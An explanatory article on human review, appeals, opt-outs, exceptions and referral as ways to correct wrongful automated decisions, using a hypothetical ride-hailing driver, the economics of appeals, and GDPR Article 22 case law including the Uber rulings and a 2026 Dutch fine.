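# Bypass channels for high-stakes automated decisions: human review, appeals and opt-outs as protection against an organisation's own algorithm

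## What is a bypass channel, and what forms does it take?

A bypass channel is any route, offered by the organisation or required by law, that lets the person affected by a decision have their case decided by some means other than the algorithm alone. Banks, insurers, employers, welfare agencies and online platforms use software to decide who gets a loan, a course of treatment, a job interview, a benefit payment or an account. Many of them provide bypass channels, such as a form to request human review, a box to tick beforehand to opt out, or a rule that exempts certain cases. Tricking the algorithm, for instance by stuffing a CV with keywords, does not count.

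Joyce, a hypothetical driver, works for a ride-hailing company whose software gives every account a fraud score from 0 to 100 and closes any account that reaches 80. One week she replaces a broken phone and drives the same passenger to and from a dialysis clinic three times, always paid for with the same card. The company sees the same pattern of a new device, repeated short trips and a single card from drivers who invent trips to collect bonuses, so her score reaches 86 and the software closes her account. The company's rules define fraud as charging for trips that never took place, but all of Joyce's trips did. The closure is therefore a wrongful decision, meaning an adverse decision that the organisation's own rules would not support if correctly applied to the true facts.

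### Four ways round the score

The affected person starts an opt-out before the algorithm decides, and gets whatever procedure the organisation runs in its place. Joyce could have asked, when she signed up, for staff to check her account by hand, and the score would then never have been used to decide anything about her. The drawback is that people have to opt out before they know of any problem, and in January Joyce had no reason to expect trouble in March.

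An appeal is a request to reconsider an adverse decision. For example, Joyce sends in the repair receipt and the clinic's address, and a member of the fraud team compares them with the trip records. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes contesting a decision as a backward-looking ability and lists possible remedies ranging from review and correction to a rerun of the whole procedure. These remedies are very different, since rerunning the same software on the same data will give Joyce 86 again. An appeal also doesn't always lead to a human. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) noted that if European law allows people to contest a decision without also invoking their right to human intervention, the new decision could be made without human involvement. "Reviewer" therefore means the person or system that decides the case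 after the bypass.

Some regulators accept an appeal in place of an opt-out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) let a business skip the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. An opt-out would have prevented the closure in Joyce's case, whereas she could appeal only after it happened.

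Researchers use the term "recourse" for advice on how to score better. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) distinguishes people who seek recourse, and accept the decision as correct, from people who contest it because they think it is wrong. If the company told Joyce to vary her trips for three months and reapply, she would have recourse but no bypass channel, because the software would still decide alone.

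An exception is a standing rule that exempts certain kinds of case from the algorithm's ordinary result. The company might have a rule that trips to hospitals and clinics never count towards the fraud score. The organisation (or a legislature) writes the rule in advance, though the affected person may have to show that it applies to them. A standing exception therefore protects only people whose kind of case someone foresaw. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, point out that a decision-maker who could identify beforehand everyone a rule doesn't fit would simply correct the rule. They use "exception" differently, to mean a person the rule doesn't fit, and argue that the decision-maker should take care to rule out that someone is an exception before applying the rule to them, with more care where the risk of harm is greater. The right they describe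 is much broader than a standing exception, and a person can invoke it without proving that the rule made a mistake.

In the last form, referral, Joyce doesn't have to do anything. The system sends doubtful cases to a person. For example, every score between 70 and 90 might go to the fraud team before anything happens to the account. Computer scientists call this the reject option, and *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) traces it back to at least 1957. The basic version, which *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) sets out, assigns a fixed penalty *c* to handing a case over. If a wrong decision has a penalty of 1 and the system has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for deciding alone is 1 − *p*, so the system should refer the case whenever 1 − *p* is larger than *c*. With *c* at 0.1, it decides alone only when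 it is at least 90% confident.

That rule ignores how good the human reviewer is. *Calibrated Learning to Defer* credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with the next step, "learning to defer", which models the human decision-maker together with the software so that each case can go to whichever is more likely to get it right. Both approaches rely on the system's own estimate of its uncertainty. Joyce's 86 falls inside the band for referral, but nobody would have reviewed her case if the same innocent week had produced a 95.

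| Form | Who starts it | When | Who then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | The affected person | Before the algorithm decides | Whoever runs the alternative procedure, usually staff |
| Appeal | The affected person | After an adverse decision | A reviewer, usually but not always human |
| Exception | The organisation or the law, by a standing rule | In advance, for every case that fits | The rule itself, or a person it names |
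| Referral | The system | When it is unsure, normally before the outcome | A member of staff |

An override, in which a staff member departs from the algorithm's output, does not belong in this table. For example, a support agent might happen to open Joyce's file, see the clinic trips and switch the account back on. Joyce cannot demand this. She cannot request a referral either, but the system's rules give one to every score in the band, whereas an override depends on whether an employee looks at the file and is willing to act. *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, a chapter of non-binding Biden-era White House guidance that is now archived, describes a patient whom a hospital refused pain medication because its software had mixed up her records with her dog's. She tracked down the explanation herself. The doctors could also see the mistake but were afraid to override the system,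 so she went without the medication.

A decision process can include a person without giving those affected a way to reach that person. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, distinguish between a human who forms part of the decision itself and one who steps in only on request under European data protection law. They add that the affected person may not know the first human is there, because no individual right provides for notice of that human's involvement or access to them.

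### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The company's system combines inputs (device, trips, payment cards) into a score that estimates how likely fraud is, then compares the score with a threshold to produce an outcome. A lender's system works the same way, but its score estimates how likely repayment is.

Such a system can go wrong in two directions. It can close an honest driver's account, which statisticians call a false positive, or leave a fraudulent account open, a false negative. Only the first is a wrongful decision in the sense used here, since the fraudster has no complaint. Suppose the company has 10,000 accounts and 100 of them are fraudulent. These invented figures show what happens as it moves the threshold:

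| Close accounts at | Fraudulent accounts closed | Fraudulent accounts missed | Honest accounts closed | Share of closures that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 10 | 297 | 77% |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 99 | 55% |
| 90 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest drivers. No threshold prevents both missed fraud and false accusations, because the software rates some honest drivers as more suspicious than some fraudsters. The company's preferred threshold depends on how much each error costs it, and that calculation includes Joyce's lost earnings only if someone adds them.

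The middle row also shows why a good accuracy figure offers little reassurance to the person affected. At a threshold of 80, the system treats 98.8% of accounts correctly, yet more than half of its closures are wrongful because honest drivers far outnumber dishonest ones. Cen and Raghavan point out that accuracy is an average, so it guarantees nothing for any one individual. They list several reasons why a model may fit someone badly. The training data may contain too few similar cases, the model may be too simple for the pattern, or the developers may have trained it on a different population. The inputs may also omit the relevant fact, as when a computer science department selects graduate students on undergraduate major and grades alone and misses a good applicant whose experience came from a job.

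Joyce's case is of that last kind, because the software has no field for a repair receipt. Cases like hers are probably the best technical argument for a bypass channel. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, but a reviewer who sees information the software lacked, and not just the number 86, can reopen her account without letting any fraudster through.

### Appeal rate and overturn rate

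Two figures come up wherever organisations publish records of their channels. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer reverses, wholly or partly. Take the 179 closures at the threshold of 80, and suppose the following:

| | Honest drivers | Fraudulent accounts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts closed | 99 | 80 | 179 |
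| Closures appealed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Accounts reopened on appeal | 24 | 2 | 26 |

The appeal rate is 22% (40 of 179), and the overturn rate is 65% (26 of 40). Neither rate uses the number of wrongful closures as its denominator. An outsider sees only the right-hand column, so they cannot tell that appeals corrected 24 of the 99 wrongful closures, or about a quarter.

### Three tests of protection

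That quarter is closer to what Joyce would want to know, and it is still too generous, because it ignores how long the 24 drivers waited. A channel protects someone from a wrongful decision only if the person reaches it, the reviewer then decides correctly, and the correction comes in time and takes effect. Suppose 15 of the 24 got their accounts back before they missed a rent payment. Then

share protected = 30/99 × 24/30 × 15/24 = 15/99, or about 15%.

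Each fraction looks tolerable on its own, except perhaps the first, but the harm comes from their combined effect. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, in which each stage depends on the one before it and a failure at any stage blocks the challenge. It classifies these failures but does not say which is most common in practice.

An appeal channel can be hard to use. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports a survey by Myers West of social media users who had lost content, of whom 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some who had not appealed did not know how to, or did not think anyone would answer. Some who had appealed had been told of the option but not how to use it. Other bypass channels also have to reach the cases that need them. A referral has to catch the mistakes the algorithm makes with confidence as well as those it is unsure about, and an exception has to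 cover the cases that actually arise.

The second test concerns the reviewer. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) warns that people bring their own biases to a case. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Reviewers can also be too lenient, as with the two fraudulent accounts reinstated in the table above. Identifying such errors requires a standard for what a correct decision would be, and *Beyond Explanation* lists among its failures the "forum without standards", an appeal with no clear criteria for success. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks for a second look that is "more than theatrical", and proposes a duty to respond to the substantial points a person raises. Joyce could check for herself whether the reply mentions the dialysis trips.

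The White House guidance is unusually concrete about how a new decision should take effect. The decision should reach every part of the automated system, the organisation should undo the consequences of the old one, and safeguards should help stop the same error from recurring. Joyce's account may be open again on Friday, but she may still be missing her bonus. And if the software still doesn't account for the clinic, the next week of dialysis trips could trigger another closure.

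### High stakes and the cost of delay

A wrongly filtered email and a wrongly closed account are the same kind of error, but the email doesn't need a tribunal. High-stakes decisions, here, are those that affect a person's income, medical care, liberty, housing or access to work. Official lists partly overlap with this one. The Californian regulations cover financial and lending services, housing, education, health care, and employment or independent contracting. They also mention termination, so they would probably cover a driver like Joyce. Colorado's AI Act also covers insurance, legal services and essential government services, according to *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025). The test for federal agencies is broader and vaguer. A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for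 decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, according to *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton.

Some of these harms cannot be repaired by a later correction. Cen and Raghavan cite *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the individual offender first, because the penalty is irrevocable. Most high-stakes decisions are less final, but delay can still cause harm. If Joyce's appeal takes three weeks and succeeds, she has still gone three weeks without earnings while her rent remained due. The White House guidance classes systems that can withhold wages or impose immediate financial penalties as time-critical, and calls for human review to be available immediately or, where possible, before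 the harm occurs.

An appeal has what lawyers call suspensive effect if the decision does not take effect while it is under review. American ballot "curing" comes close to this. When a signature-matching system wrongly flags a postal ballot, laws in at least 24 states, by the White House's count, let the voter correct the problem and have the vote counted. If the company's appeals had suspensive effect, Joyce could keep driving and earning until the fraud team had reviewed the case. So could the owners of the 80 fraudulent accounts if they appealed, which is the company's reason to resist the idea.

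## Why would an organisation build a way around its own algorithm?

A bypass channel costs money. The ride-hailing company has to pay staff to reread files its software has already dealt with, and some of the accounts they reopen will be fraudulent. It could spend the same money on better software. A similar question arises in courts, where the state pays a second judge to look at a case again when it could pay for a better first judge.

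The best-known economic answer comes from Steven Shavell. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), he argued that people who lose a case have information about whether the court made a mistake. An appeals process that uses this information can be cheaper than improving the first court, because a better first court would cost more in every case, while the second court hears only the cases that losers bring to it.

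### Who finds it worth appealing

Write *q* for the chance of success as the affected person sees it, *B* for what they gain if the reviewer reverses the decision, and *c* for what the appeal costs them in money, time and trouble. They appeal if

*qB* > *c*.

Suppose that getting her account back is worth $2,000 to Joyce, and that collecting the papers and waiting on the phone costs her the equivalent of $300. She knows the trips took place and puts her chances at 80%, so the appeal is worth $1,600 to her and she makes it. A driver who invented his trips also has $2,000 at stake, but no clinic to confirm them. He puts his chances at 10%, so an appeal is worth $200 to him, and he doesn't make one.

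If *q*<sub>w</sub> is the chance of success for a wronged person and *q*<sub>r</sub> the chance for someone rightly refused, only the wronged appeal when

*q*<sub>r</sub>*B* < *c* < *q*<sub>w</sub>*B*.

Here any appeal cost between $200 and $1,600 works. Shavell states the same condition in his *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996), and adds that the authorities can restore it by charging a fee if appeals are so cheap that every loser brings one, or by paying a subsidy if they are so expensive that nobody does.

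That remedy works less well when people differ, because a single fee cannot suit everyone if $300 of trouble is trivial to one driver and too much for another. Also, *q* is only a belief. Joyce knows her trips took place because she drove them, but many people have nothing to check the decision against. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes Aisha, a hypothetical mortgage applicant whom a bank's software refuses because her ratio of debt to income looks too high. The ratio might be wrong because of a clerical error or an outdated record. If Aisha never sees the figure, she has little reason to think the bank wronged her and may not appeal. The paper suggests that the bank ask applicants to confirm that its records about them are correct.

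The reviewer must also be able to tell the two groups apart. If the company answered appeals by rerunning its software on the same data, Joyce and the fraudster would both fail, and no fee or subsidy could separate them.

Schwartz's *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* points out that if only wronged people appeal, an appeal is itself evidence of a mistake, yet the appeal judges in Shavell's model ignore that evidence and look only at what happened at trial. A reviewer who drew the inference could grant every appeal unread, but fraudsters would soon start appealing too. Shavell's reply reports that the civil procedure teachers he asked would think it unseemly for a judge to cite the fact that someone appealed as a reason. No such convention binds a company's fraud team, which might instead assume that anyone who complains is trying to cheat.

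### Ten thousand refusals

Appeals can be useful even if the two groups overlap a good deal. Suppose an agency's software refuses 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly refused, 40% appeal, compared with 5% of those correctly refused. Among the refusals that are appealed, reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful ones and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones.

| | Wrongful refusals | Correct refusals | All |
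|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 400 | 450 | 850 |
| Reversals | 320 | 45 | 365 |
| Refusals that stand | 680 | 8,955 | 9,635 |

The reviewers overturn 43% of the refusals they read, and 320 of the 365 reversals are deserved. If they had instead read 850 refusals chosen at random, they would have found about 85 wrongful ones and corrected 68 of them, while also reversing about 77 correct refusals. They would have to read 4,000 randomly chosen files to correct 320 wrongful refusals.

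The whole advantage comes from the gap between the two appeal rates. Someone wrongly refused is eight times as likely to appeal as someone rightly refused, so wrongful refusals make up 47% of the files reviewers see, compared with 10% of all refusals. If both groups appealed at 40%, the reviewers would get 4,000 files, and only 10% would be wrongful refusals, the same share as in a random sample.

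Even so, 680 wrongful refusals stand. The reviewers wrongly upheld 80, and nobody appealed the other 600, so perfect reviewers could have corrected only 80 more. The result depends heavily on the invented 40% appeal rate. At 4%, the same reviewers would correct 32 of 1,000 wrongful refusals.

### The price of a second look

People who appeal pay only part of the cost, so they may appeal too often. In an example from Shavell (2010), *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, a reversal is worth $250,000 and an appeal costs $100,000, of which the appellant pays $40,000 and the opponent and the court pay $30,000 each. The appellant gains from appealing whenever the chance of success is above 16%, but the appeal is worth its total cost only above 40%. Shavell notes that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail.

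The gap is much smaller for a routine software decision. If a review costs the company $50 in staff time, Joyce would appeal if her chance of success were above 15%, and including the company's cost raises the threshold for a worthwhile appeal only to 17.5%. There may also be too few appeals, because appellants ignore how a reversal affects other people. If Joyce's case led the company to exempt clinic trips, every driver with a dialysis patient would benefit, but she has no reason to count their benefit in her *B*.

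Shavell proposes letting appellants ask for a cheap first look before a full appeal. In his example, the first look costs the parties and the court $20,000 and shows whether a case has a 10% or a 90% chance of success. The court hears a full appeal only if the chance is 90%. For a case that starts at 50%, going straight to a full appeal produces an average net benefit of $25,000. Taking the first look raises that to $42,500, because half the cases stop before anyone spends the $100,000 that a full appeal costs. Here the first look is the best choice for cases that start between 23% and 69%. Weaker cases should not be appealed at all, and stronger ones should go straight to a full appeal. He found no legal system that gives appellants this choice.

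An organisation could copy the idea by having a clerk spend five minutes checking whether a letter mentions a fact the software lacked. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* similarly distinguishes a "triggering standard", which is enough evidence to start a review, from an "overturn standard", which is enough to reverse the decision. But the first look could become a way to get rid of appeals. Shavell warns that a court that puts too much weight on its own time will turn too many appeals away, and an organisation that pays for the reviews is tempted to do the same.

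### Facts the software doesn't have

People affected by a wrong decision often know what the mistake is. An algorithm uses a fixed set of features, the facts its designers chose to record, and an appeal lets the person add others.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* gives this idea a formal definition. Let *X* be the recorded features, and suppose a lender approves a loan when the probability of repayment given *X* is above a threshold *τ*. Extra facts *E* are "overruling evidence" for an applicant if adding them moves the probability to the other side of *τ*:

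P(repays | *X*) ≤ *τ* but P(repays | *X*, *E*) > *τ*, or the reverse.

An applicant can challenge a refusal without showing that the model is faulty. The recorded features may justify the refusal, but a fact missing from them can show that it is wrong. The paper's example is a student accused of cheating who produces her drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. In its example of a missing fact, a hospital's model rates Yaojun, a vegan, at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model has picked up a real pattern, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. If the model is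 right about 95% of patients, he needs a reason to think he belongs to the other 5%, and his diagnosis provides one. However, he must know enough about diet, anaemia and his own disease to see why the diagnosis matters.

Considering extra evidence should improve decisions on average. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* presents a theorem that the expected number of wrong decisions does not rise when the decision-maker considers *E* as well as *X*. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker's probabilities are exactly right both with and without *E*. For a plain count of errors, it also requires a decision threshold of one half.

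As a counterexample, suppose a lender approves people whose chance of repaying is above 80%, and 100 applicants have identical files. Of these, 82 would repay, so the lender approves them all and makes 18 mistakes. A new document then splits them into two groups of 50, in which 39 (78%) and 43 (86%) would repay. The lender now refuses the first group, and its mistakes rise to 46, with 39 good customers refused and 7 bad loans. An 80% threshold counts one bad loan as equal to four lost customers, so the lender's weighted losses still fall from 72 to 67. The general guarantee therefore covers errors as the organisation weights them, but doesn't protect the 39 people wrongly refused because of the new document.

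Appeals avoid that problem, because people who appeal have already been refused, so new facts can't leave them worse off. But they will bring only the facts that help them, so a reviewer who takes every document at face value will approve too many people. The organisation also has no model for assessing whatever a person might bring. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* expects a negotiation in which the person has to explain why the new fact changes the odds. It argues that organisations have most reason to listen when their model predicts poorly or gives an uncertain prediction for the person. Sometimes no helpful evidence exists yet, as with an applicant who will repay only because she later wins the lottery.

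### How the other channels find mistakes

In January, when Joyce could have opted out, her chance of a wrongful closure was 1%, because the software closes 99 of 9,900 honest accounts at a threshold of 80. Even if manual checks never went wrong, opting out would have been worth only $20 to her, compared with $1,600 for the appeal in March, so most honest drivers wouldn't fill in the form.

Fraudsters might opt out of the automated decision because the software catches 80 out of every 100 of them. If staff are easier to fool, the opt-out helps fraudsters most. Opt-outs make more sense for people who already know that the software is likely to get their case wrong, such as a patient with an unusual diagnosis or someone who shares a name with a bad debtor.

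An exception for clinic trips would also protect drivers who would never have appealed, and it would cost the company almost nothing per case. Somebody has to think of the exception first, and appeals are a good source of ideas. Ten letters about dialysis, for example, would give the company good reason to write the rule. It would then need a way to confirm the trips, since fraudsters can invent journeys to clinics too.

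With referral, the software selects which cases go to a reviewer. It refers a case when its estimated chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold that reflects the burden of a review. This helps people who wouldn't appeal, but it misses confident errors. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical recorded features, and refusal is the right decision for 950 of them. The software is 95% confident in refusing each one, and that confidence is accurate. With a threshold of 0.1, it refers nobody and wrongly refuses 50 people. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would send all 1,000 to a reviewer, because nothing in the data distinguishes the 50 from the rest.

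Comparing several models can reveal some uncertainty that a single model's output doesn't show. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* discusses "predictive multiplicity", which occurs when models built by the same process from the same data give different predictions for the same person. Suppose developers train 100 such models, and 30 would approve an applicant while 70 would refuse her. If her recorded details are correct, a model picked at random from that process has at least about a 30% chance of misjudging what those details warrant. An organisation could refer her case even if the model it actually uses reports high confidence. But none of the 100 models would have Joyce's repair receipt in its data, so they could all classify her as a fraudster.

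### Motives other than accuracy

An organisation may build a bypass channel to get people to accept its decisions. Someone who has explained their side to a person and received a proper answer may resent a refusal less than someone who has only seen a score. A channel built for this reason can therefore succeed without correcting any mistakes.

Others build a channel because the law requires one. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, warns that the right to contest automated decisions in European data protection law could become a useless "paper right" if it means no more than access to a human or a chance to express an opinion. An organisation interested only in compliance has little reason to offer more than that if regulators accept it.

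A human reviewer can also take the blame. Sarra describes the dilemma of an employee who checks a system that usually outperforms people. The employee can confirm its decision, or change it and explain to the employer why the system was wrong this time. He expects employees to keep confirming, even though the arrangement puts responsibility on them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem, in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. If a reviewer with four minutes per file upholds the closure of Joyce's account, the company can say that a trained specialist checked it.

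Finally, a channel can be cheaper than a better system. In the earlier example of 10,000 refusals, if each review costs the agency $50, the 850 appeals cost $42,500 and correct 320 wrongful refusals, at about $133 each. A new model would cost $200,000 and cut wrongful refusals from 1,000 to 500, at $400 per refusal prevented, so the agency keeps the old model.

Having the channel also makes the new model look like worse value, because appeals would have corrected some of the errors it prevents. With both the channel and the new model, 340 wrongful refusals would stand instead of 680, so the extra $200,000 would remove 340 at about $588 each. This might be a sensible use of a limited budget if the agency counted every wrongful refusal as a cost. But the agency spends nothing on reviews for the 600 people who never appeal, and their losses don't appear in its accounts.

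Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, identifies an opposite effect, in which the threat of appeal leads adjudicators to make better decisions in the first place. If they anticipate appeals well enough to prevent them, this improvement uses no resources. Software doesn't respond to that threat. The managers who choose the model and the threshold might, but only if reversals cost their department money or embarrass it.

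### Telling the motives apart

An organisation's stated reason is weak evidence of its motive, because any organisation would say it wants to get decisions right. Its behaviour is better evidence. An organisation that mainly wants to correct errors would show people the data it used about them, so they can judge whether they have a case. It would let reviewers consider more than the score, and it would check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Random checks are an expensive way to correct mistakes, but without them the agency in the example would have no direct way to learn about the 600.

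*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that organisations can have reasons to hide errors instead, since their discovery may damage trust or lead to liability. Refusing to show people their own data would fit that motive, although a company may also have real trade secrets to protect or worry about helping fraudsters.

If the aim is to avoid paying for a better system, reviewers will keep reversing the same mistake one case at a time, so that the tenth driver with a dialysis patient gets her account back but the rule stays the same. If the aim is to make people feel heard, the organisation will probably track complaints and satisfaction but not whether its reviewers were right. If the aim is to shift blame, the internal paperwork may show it. A reviewer who must write a justification to depart from the score, but not to confirm it, has the incentives that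 Sarra describes.

These motives often overlap, and a channel built for a poor reason can still reopen Joyce's account. Compliance is probably the easiest motive to spot, because the company offers the channel only where the law requires it. If the same software closes drivers' accounts in Paris and Chicago, but the company offers human review only in Paris, the law is the most likely explanation.

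## What does the law require, and what counts as human review?

In Paris, the relevant law is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. It restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. Companies and courts have therefore argued over how much a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated. Two of the most important disputes concern Uber, a company much like Joyce's.

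### Article 22, step by step

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Joyce's case clearly meets both conditions, since no employee looked at her account before it closed, and the closure left her without her income.

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Bristows. The rule therefore applies whether or not Joyce invokes it, although the word "right" might suggest that she has to object first.

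The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Joyce's company would probably point to its contract with her. But it would have to show that automated closure was necessary, and European regulators say in their guidelines that automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would also work. Consent would be harder to rely on, because it has to be freely given and a driver who refuses may not be able to work.

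An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must provide safeguards that, at a minimum, let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them.

A person therefore has to take part before the company closes Joyce's account, unless an exception applies. Under the contract exception, the software can close the account first, and Joyce can ask for a person to get involved afterwards.

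### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

Many decisions involve two organisations, one that calculates a score and another that acts on it. In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a bank had refused a loan to the applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. On that view, Article 22 might not have covered either company, since SCHUFA decided nothing and the bank could say that an employee had handled the application.

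The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, describes two arguments behind the ruling. First, the German court that referred the case had found that a poor SCHUFA score led to refusal in almost all cases. Second, a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because people have a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision only if the law treats it as automated. A bank that buys a score usually can't explain how the agency calculated it.

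The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having one organisation produce a score and another act on it. If Joyce's company bought its fraud scores from a vendor and its staff closed every account that scored above 80, the vendor might be making automated decisions. The court gave no percentage for how closely the second organisation has to follow the score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the CJEU explained in February 2025 what that information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court said the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to say how different data would have changed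 the result. If the company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The court linked this right to the right to contest a decision. If the company told Joyce that her score would have been 74 without the three card payments, she would know to send in the clinic's address.

### Two employees in Kraków

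Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that its software searched for fraud using dozens of rules and that two members of a risk team then made the decision. It said internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

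According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber said that both employees had to agree before it deactivated an account, and the district court found that this human involvement was meaningful. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers.

The appeal court found no evidence that the employees had made any difference to the decisions. Uber had not explained how they influenced them, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted these three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, says that the risk team worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown its checks to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

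The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible. The court did not require every reviewer to hold an interview, but an interview is good evidence of involvement because the reviewer can learn something the software didn't know, such as the dialysis clinic in Joyce's case.

The finding also weakened that driver's claim to an explanation, because the Dutch court limited the right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions. Having a human reviewer can therefore entitle a driver to less information about how the software assessed him. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises this limit. He notes that Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, and argues that people need an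 explanation whenever an algorithm plays a crucial part, even if a human makes the final decision.

Uber had to tell the drivers who won which factors the software considered and their relative weight, in aggregate form. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court replied that protecting those secrets didn't justify withholding everything. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply in two drivers' cases, plus another €4,000 a day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from ADCU, the union that backed the drivers.

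### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. A human rights group had taken a complaint from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, the CNIL, and the case then passed to the AP because of where Uber has its headquarters. The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dates the incidents to 2018–2022, although some news reports give 2020–2022.

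The AP found that Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, and accepting a trip without intending to complete it.

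The AP says no employees were involved in these deactivations, whereas in the 2023 case the judges had to decide whether two employees had done enough to count as human review. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" and says the decisions affected drivers significantly because they could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in a statement quoted by the trade publication PPC Land: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

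Uber disputes some of these facts. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a human reviewed any permanent deactivation for fraud, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports Uber as saying it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which could imply that it once did. But this is a reporter's paraphrase of a statement about current policy, so it is weak evidence that Uber admitted doing so.

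Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That works out to about €6.5 million per driver. However, the count of 126 covers only one year and excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and the AP has not published the total number of drivers affected. The fine's calculation also starts from the company's size. According to PPC Land, the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of €44.5 billion, below the legal maximum of 4%.

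According to the official summary, Uber has stopped the violations and is still awaiting a final decision on its appeal. The judges will have to establish whether software alone ever permanently removed a driver. Temporary suspensions are a separate question, because even a short one can cost a driver a week's rent.

Another case could apply Article 22 to much more of such companies' daily operations. In a collective claim published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, a foundation argues that Uber also breaks the prohibition when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. Uber can have a person review an account before closing it, but could hardly have someone approve every ride before the app offers it to a driver. If the foundation wins, Uber may have to rely on an exception or change how the system works.

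### Does a later appeal cure an automated decision?

Uber responded to the fine by saying that its policies let drivers dispute suspensions. Letting people dispute a decision probably doesn't make it lawful if Article 22(1) otherwise prohibits it. *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, an analysis by the compliance company Kaamel, argues that an appeal is a remedy and does not change how the organisation made the original decision.

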